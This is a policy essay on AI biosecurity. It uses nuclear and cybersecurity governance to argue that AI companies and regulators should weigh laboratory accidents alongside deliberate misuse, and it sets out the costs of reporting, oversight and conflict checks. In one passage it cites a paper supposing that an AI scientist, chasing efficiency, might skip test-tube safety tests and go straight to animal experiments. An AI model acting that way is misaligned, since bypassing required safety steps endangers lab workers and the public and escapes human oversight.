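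Finally, GovAI calls for physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which experiments must stop until somebody reviews them. A laboratory might halt its robots if an air-pressure sensor failed or if results differed sharply from the plan. Of the four measures, this one most resembles nuclear design rules. American nuclear plants had to add much of their security after they were built, but many self-driving laboratories do not exist yet and could be designed to meet the standards from the start.

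GovAI describes biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence but "not a substitute" for measures against the "catastrophic tail", the rare events that would do the most harm. None of its four measures requires a company to weaken its safeguards against misuse. They would take some time from the specialists and officials who also work on misuse, although the registry and the access checks could share staff and systems with existing security work.

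### The case for concentrating on misuse

The AI companies' own argument for focusing on attacks is that attacks could do more harm. Their frameworks are meant for the worst harms, and an attacker can choose the most dangerous pathogen available and release it where it would spread fastest. An accident involves whatever a laboratory is working on, usually behind several layers of containment.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that AI can replace practical knowledge that used to take scientists decades to acquire. It considers the design of pathogens with AI the long-term threat with the gravest consequences. It accepts that attackers still need laboratories, equipment and trained people, but thinks these needs are becoming less of an obstacle. If so, waiting for a record of attacks before preparing would be a mistake.

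A meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025 also concentrated on misuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that they discussed accidental releases as well, but that they looked particularly at deliberate misuse. The federation then listed five policy options:

- a rapid way to measure uplift
- a long-term research programme on the risks
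- stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA
- access to AI models that depends on the level of risk
- better coordination within government.

None of the five is specifically about training or containment in laboratories, although a research programme could include them. Some participants also favoured "no-regret" measures that reduce harm from a range of threats, such as detecting anomalies early. These measures would also help after an accident, but they are hard to build well. BioWatch, an American system for detecting biological attacks on cities, has often raised false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes.

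The experts also disagreed about how much AI helps would-be attackers. Some thought a lack of practical skill and the variability of experiments would continue to limit them. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Models have improved enormously since then, so reassuring results from that research are weak evidence about current ones. But a model that answers questions well may still be a poor guide to physical work, and tests of knowledge alone are not enough to estimate how many attacks it would make possible.

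A focus on the most severe harms does not justify leaving out accidents. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wants narrow rules for AI models that could lead to the "accidental or deliberate creation" of pathogens capable of causing mass casualties worldwide. Such rules would keep a very high bar for severity without requiring that anyone intend the harm. Companies could likewise extend their highest thresholds to cover models that might lead an honest researcher to create something dangerous and lose control of it.

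Terrorists and honest researchers would then call for different safeguards. An AI company loses nothing of value by refusing to help a terrorist, but refusing to help an honest researcher may block work on a vaccine. Checking honest researchers' training and containment would probably do more good than refusing them. AI companies cannot inspect laboratories themselves, so they would have to rely on certificates from someone who can.

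## Whether the nuclear and cyber record applies to AI biosecurity

Anyone who uses nuclear and cyber governance as a warning for AI biosecurity relies on four premises:

1. Nuclear and cyber governance suffered harm from the kind of event they prepared for less.
2. Their uneven preparation caused that harm.
3. AI biosecurity prepares unevenly in a similar way.
4. The features of nuclear plants and computer networks that made uneven preparation harmful are also present in biology done with AI.

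The warning fails if any of the four claims is false. GovAI's case for biosafety could still hold, because it rests mainly on past laboratory accidents and the expected growth in laboratory work.

### Where the harm fell

Nuclear governance prepared less for attacks than for accidents. When the NRC tightened its security rules for power reactors in 2009, it acknowledged that it had not significantly revised them for nearly 30 years. The IAEA still does more on safety than on security. In 2023 it carried out 55 reviews and advisory missions on safety compared with eight on security, and 172 training activities on safety compared with 125 on security, according to its *Nuclear Safety and Security*.

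Yet accidents caused nearly all the recorded deaths and contamination. The harm came from the side that received more attention, whereas the warning depends on harm from the side that received less. Someone defending the premise could point to other harms, such as uranium that smugglers may still hold, or to the expense of adding security late. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis* put the cost of the 2009 rule to the industry at about $590 million over 30 years, on top of what plants had already spent to meet the earlier security orders. The commission expected companies building on new sites to pay the same or less, because they would not have to rework existing plans. So adding security late probably cost money, but the commission did not estimate how much. Half of the $590 million was for computer security, which was a much smaller concern when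 the commission wrote the old rules.

Cybersecurity fits the premise better. American reporting laws mostly leave out ordinary accidents, and faulty updates have caused some very large outages. But European telecoms regulators had collected incident reports, whatever the cause, for more than a decade, and accidents still caused most of the disruption in 2024. So accidents can still do a lot of harm even where officials pay attention to them. The harm might have been greater without the reports, but checking that would take comparable American figures, which no American agency collects across industries.

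### How uneven attention causes harm

Uneven attention can do harm when nobody is responsible for watching a danger, when managers move people and money from one danger to another, or when a measure against attackers itself causes an accident.

The evidence is strongest for collisions between preventing attacks and preventing accidents. The CrowdStrike crash and Cloudflare's December 2025 outage both began with work meant to protect customers from attackers. Moving half of a government's cybersecurity budget to preventing accidents would probably not have prevented either outage, because the fault lay in how the companies released changes.

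The effects of not investigating an accident are hard to prove. The Cyber Safety Review Board never investigated the CrowdStrike outage, for example. An inquiry would have come too late to prevent that outage, but it might have prevented a similar one at another company.

There is little evidence, at the IAEA or elsewhere, that attention to accidents has displaced attention to attacks, or the reverse. The dispute over the agenda of the 2012 nuclear security summit comes closest, but nobody has traced any harm to it.

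Treating safety and security separately can also help. The IAEA's safety and security advisers wrote in 2023 that separate cultures had been "necessary and useful" while security was becoming a priority, and that it was now time for closer coordination. If the same is true of AI biosecurity, its focus on misuse could be reasonable early on and become a mistake only if it lasts too long. The advisers' judgement draws on experience, but they had no nuclear industry without separate cultures to compare with.

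### How uneven AI biosecurity is

The emphasis on misuse goes beyond company frameworks and laws. *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, aims to protect AI-bio capabilities from misuse and covers automated science with that aim. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers AI agents that could coordinate whole biological workflows, including laboratory automation. It describes the new challenges as biosecurity risks, including those from malicious actors, which could include accidents but does not put them first.

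Some researchers, such as Batalis, cover both accidents and attacks. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that governments or companies might spy on automated laboratories, and that an AI scientist trying to be efficient might skip test-tube safety tests and go straight to animals. The second risk counts as an accident because nobody would intend harm. The imbalance is therefore clear in company frameworks and laws but milder in research.

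Gaps in US biosafety rules weaken a common defence of the imbalance, which is that AI policy can specialise in misuse because biosafety rules already cover laboratories. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* that at least eight federal programmes share biosafety oversight, with none clearly in charge. Many requirements are conditions of federal funding, so some high-risk work at laboratories without such funding receives no federal oversight. A company that works with listed pathogens must still register with the Federal Select Agent Program, but a start-up that used AI to alter an unlisted microbe might never be inspected.

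Gaps in laboratory rules can be fixed more directly by improving those rules than by adding accident clauses to AI companies' frameworks. AI policy has a stronger reason to cover accidents when only an AI company can see the problem. If a model gave thousands of users the same wrong handling instructions, each laboratory would see at most its own spill, but the company could find the pattern in its records.

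### From reactors and software to laboratories

Engineers can reverse most software outages, as they largely did within ten days of the CrowdStrike crash, but an epidemic may be impossible to reverse.

This makes the software record a poor guide to how much harm a laboratory accident could do, and it makes preventing the few accidents that could start an epidemic more valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that laboratories have 100 accidents a year, each of which kills one worker, and that one accident in 100,000 also starts an epidemic that kills a million people. Epidemics would then kill an average of 1,000 people a year, ten times as many as the accidents kill directly. If only one accident in ten million started an epidemic, the average would be ten deaths a year, a tenth of the number killed directly.

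Nobody knows the real chance of an epidemic. Software companies learn a great deal by letting small failures happen and studying them, but biologists cannot estimate the chance of an epidemic that way. Reports of near misses therefore matter more in biology than in computing.

Another objection is that AI developers do not run the laboratories where accidents would happen. A nuclear plant's operator is responsible for both its safety and its security, so a regulator can make one company weigh them together. In biology, different organisations may supply the model, the DNA and the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intent and access to materials as well as on the AI. The paper recommends giving everyone involved responsibilities in proportion to what the AI can do.

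The software record fits this arrangement better than the nuclear record does. CrowdStrike did not run its customers' computers either, but staged releases would have limited the damage. The comparison is loose when a chatbot gives advice, because a trained scientist may notice a mistake before acting on it. It is closer when an AI agent sends commands directly to laboratory robots. A developer could then release a new version to a few laboratories first and check the results before releasing it to the others.

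Nuclear regulators also know whom they regulate. The NRC's 2009 security rule applied to 65 sites, whereas GovAI worries about hobbyists and newcomers who are unknown to inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists reports that general AI systems give more people access to biological knowledge, while specialised tools increase what experts can do. It says this complicates the "one-size-fits-all" approach that governments have historically taken to weapons of mass destruction. Rules that depend on licensing a site would cover most of the experts but few of the newcomers.

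One objection is that nuclear governance neglected security, not accidents. This can be only partly answered, because nuclear history supports at most a general warning against leaving either accidents or attacks until later. Only the cyber record suggests that accidents are the side to worry about, and its best evidence is about measures that conflicted with each other, not accidents that nobody was watching for.

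### What an analogy can do without close similarity

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is software with many uses, that it changes quickly and that private companies do much of the development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts, show what will not work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

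All three uses apply to accidents and attacks. Biologists can look for safety-security interfaces even though they have nothing like a reactor. The cost of adding security to finished nuclear plants is a warning to designers of self-driving laboratories. In one ambitious proposal, Snyder and colleagues call for an independent federal agency to oversee both the safety and the security of biological research, citing the oversight of nuclear power, aviation, finance and chemical production as precedents.

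None of these uses of the nuclear and cyber record can show how much harm a change would prevent. Hatz cites other scholars' warnings that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun with different choices. Concepts from the record can help an AI company decide what to look for, but not how much to spend.

Little of this literature deals with accidents and attacks together. Hatz sorts 43 works into four groups: the early control of new technologies, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Most of the closest works are in the last group, which is fairly new and draws on nuclear and aviation rules for audits, liability and incident reporting. One of them, by Stein and colleagues, uses cybersecurity at nuclear facilities as a model. In another group, Ding studies how the United States did or did not share nuclear safety technology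 with Russia and China. As Hatz describes them, none of the works compares the effort nuclear governance gave to accidents with the effort it gave to attacks, so specialists have done little to test the argument from precedent.

One relevant study in Hatz's review, by Stafford and colleagues, modelled a technology race and found that investing in safety can increase risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This resembles what Sagan called overcompensation. An AI company with strong filters against misuse might likewise feel safe releasing a model whose laboratory advice nobody had checked for dangerous mistakes.

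### Four practices and their costs

Four practices from nuclear and cyber governance could be useful in AI biosecurity. There is good evidence that organisations can carry them out, but very little evidence that they reduce harm.

| Practice | Evidence | Fit with AI biosecurity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting whatever the cause | EU figures let officials compare causes | Good | Staff time and protection for people who report |
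| One body reviewing both sides | Several countries have one, but nobody has compared results | Good for laboratories | A new law and a difficult transition |
| Required check for conflicts before a change | US nuclear rule since 2009, with estimated costs | Good | A few hours per change and some delay |
| Sharing security lessons with safety staff | Japan's missed opportunity before Fukushima | Good for general lessons | Risk of leaks |

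NIS2's requirement to report incidents whatever their cause would suit biology as well as computing, because people in both fields often do not know at first what happened. The IAEA's advisers make the same point about the early stages of a nuclear emergency. A laboratory worker who falls ill may have had an accident, or a colleague may have exposed them on purpose.

People also have to be willing to report. Snyder and colleagues found that American oversight of biological research either trusts institutions to police themselves or relies on threats of punishment. They recommend treating most breaches as chances to learn, increasing pressure on people who refuse to cooperate or who repeat breaches, and penalising intentional wrongdoing and recklessness immediately.

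To use invented figures, if each report took four hours of staff time at $100 an hour, 5,000 reports a year would cost laboratories $2 million. A registry such as the one GovAI proposes would also need its own staff. ENISA's experience suggests settling the categories and reporting rules before the first report arrives, because later changes can make a trend impossible to interpret.

A single body for accidents and attacks would be harder to create. Snyder and colleagues propose one that would report to the president and be separate from any agency that funds research. They note that Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom divide oversight among fewer agencies than the United States does, and rival or exceed it in research productivity. This is reasonable evidence that unified oversight need not hold back research, but it does not show that unified oversight prevents accidents or attacks.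 Snyder and colleagues also accept that there is little evidence on whether many existing requirements work, so a new agency could enforce ineffective ones more consistently.

Organisations can coordinate without merging. Members of an IAEA committee agreed to keep the safety and security frameworks separate but coordinated, according to WNTI, a trade body for nuclear transport. An AI company could do something similar, for about the cost of one salary, by adding a biosafety specialist to the team that reviews misuse. The specialist could start well before Congress debated a new agency.

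The required check has the clearest cost estimate. The check came partly from a petition by the Union of Concerned Scientists and a local campaign group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, who wanted rules on plant changes that could weaken protection against sabotage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis of Final Power Reactor Security Requirements* estimated that each site would pay $116,500 to set the check up and $40,000 a year to run it, in 2008 dollars. The annual figure assumes that a site would examine about 100 possible conflicts, each taking four hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The largest part of the initial cost was a day's training for 40 managers.

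Before the 2009 rule took effect, the NRC estimated that the check would cost all 65 sites together about $7.6 million at the start and $2.6 million a year, roughly 7% of the rule's cost over 30 years. It did not put a value on the rule's benefits, because it would have had to estimate how often saboteurs try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

An AI company could run a similar check before changing its filters. A stricter filter that stops a model from explaining how a pathogen infects people might also stop it from telling a technician how to clean up a spill. A self-driving laboratory could check whether a new internet connection that lets safety staff watch the robots would also let intruders control them. At the NRC's rates, 50 such checks a year would cost $20,000. The check should also cover safeguards already in place, which the nuclear rule does not, because companies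 wrote many of their filters with only misuse in mind.

The larger drawback is that the check would delay a company that wants to block a new form of misuse quickly. The company could block the misuse first and complete the check within a few days, since a temporary refusal is easy to reverse. But some users would lose legitimate help in the meantime, and a scientist dealing with a spill could not wait that long. The company could reduce this problem by keeping basic emergency advice available whatever else it blocks.

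Companies that make DNA to order could guard against both attacks and accidents with one check. Snyder and colleagues recommend that these suppliers ask whether a customer has a legitimate reason to possess a dangerous sequence and can handle it safely. A supplier that already checks customers' reasons would need little extra time to ask about their training and equipment. But American screening does not bind the whole private market, as the Belfer Center points out, so a customer could look for a supplier that does not ask these questions.

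Sharing security lessons with safety staff carries little risk when the lessons are general. Staff who test an AI model for misuse may find that it often recommends the wrong disinfectant or too little containment. They could warn biosafety officers about these errors without revealing how anyone got past the model's filters. Japan's regulator could have shared the lessons of B.5.b in the same way.

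The IAEA's advisers also recommend that security and safety experts train each other. In biology, that would take time from a small group. Snyder and colleagues report that the laboratory safety and security workforce is ageing rapidly and has few formal training programmes.

Sharing more detail is risky because every additional person who knows about a weakness could reveal it. Strict secrecy also has limits. Hatz cites Ord's account of how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under security that tight. AI companies could reasonably publish general warnings about unsafe advice and share details of how people get round their filters only with vetted specialists who need them.
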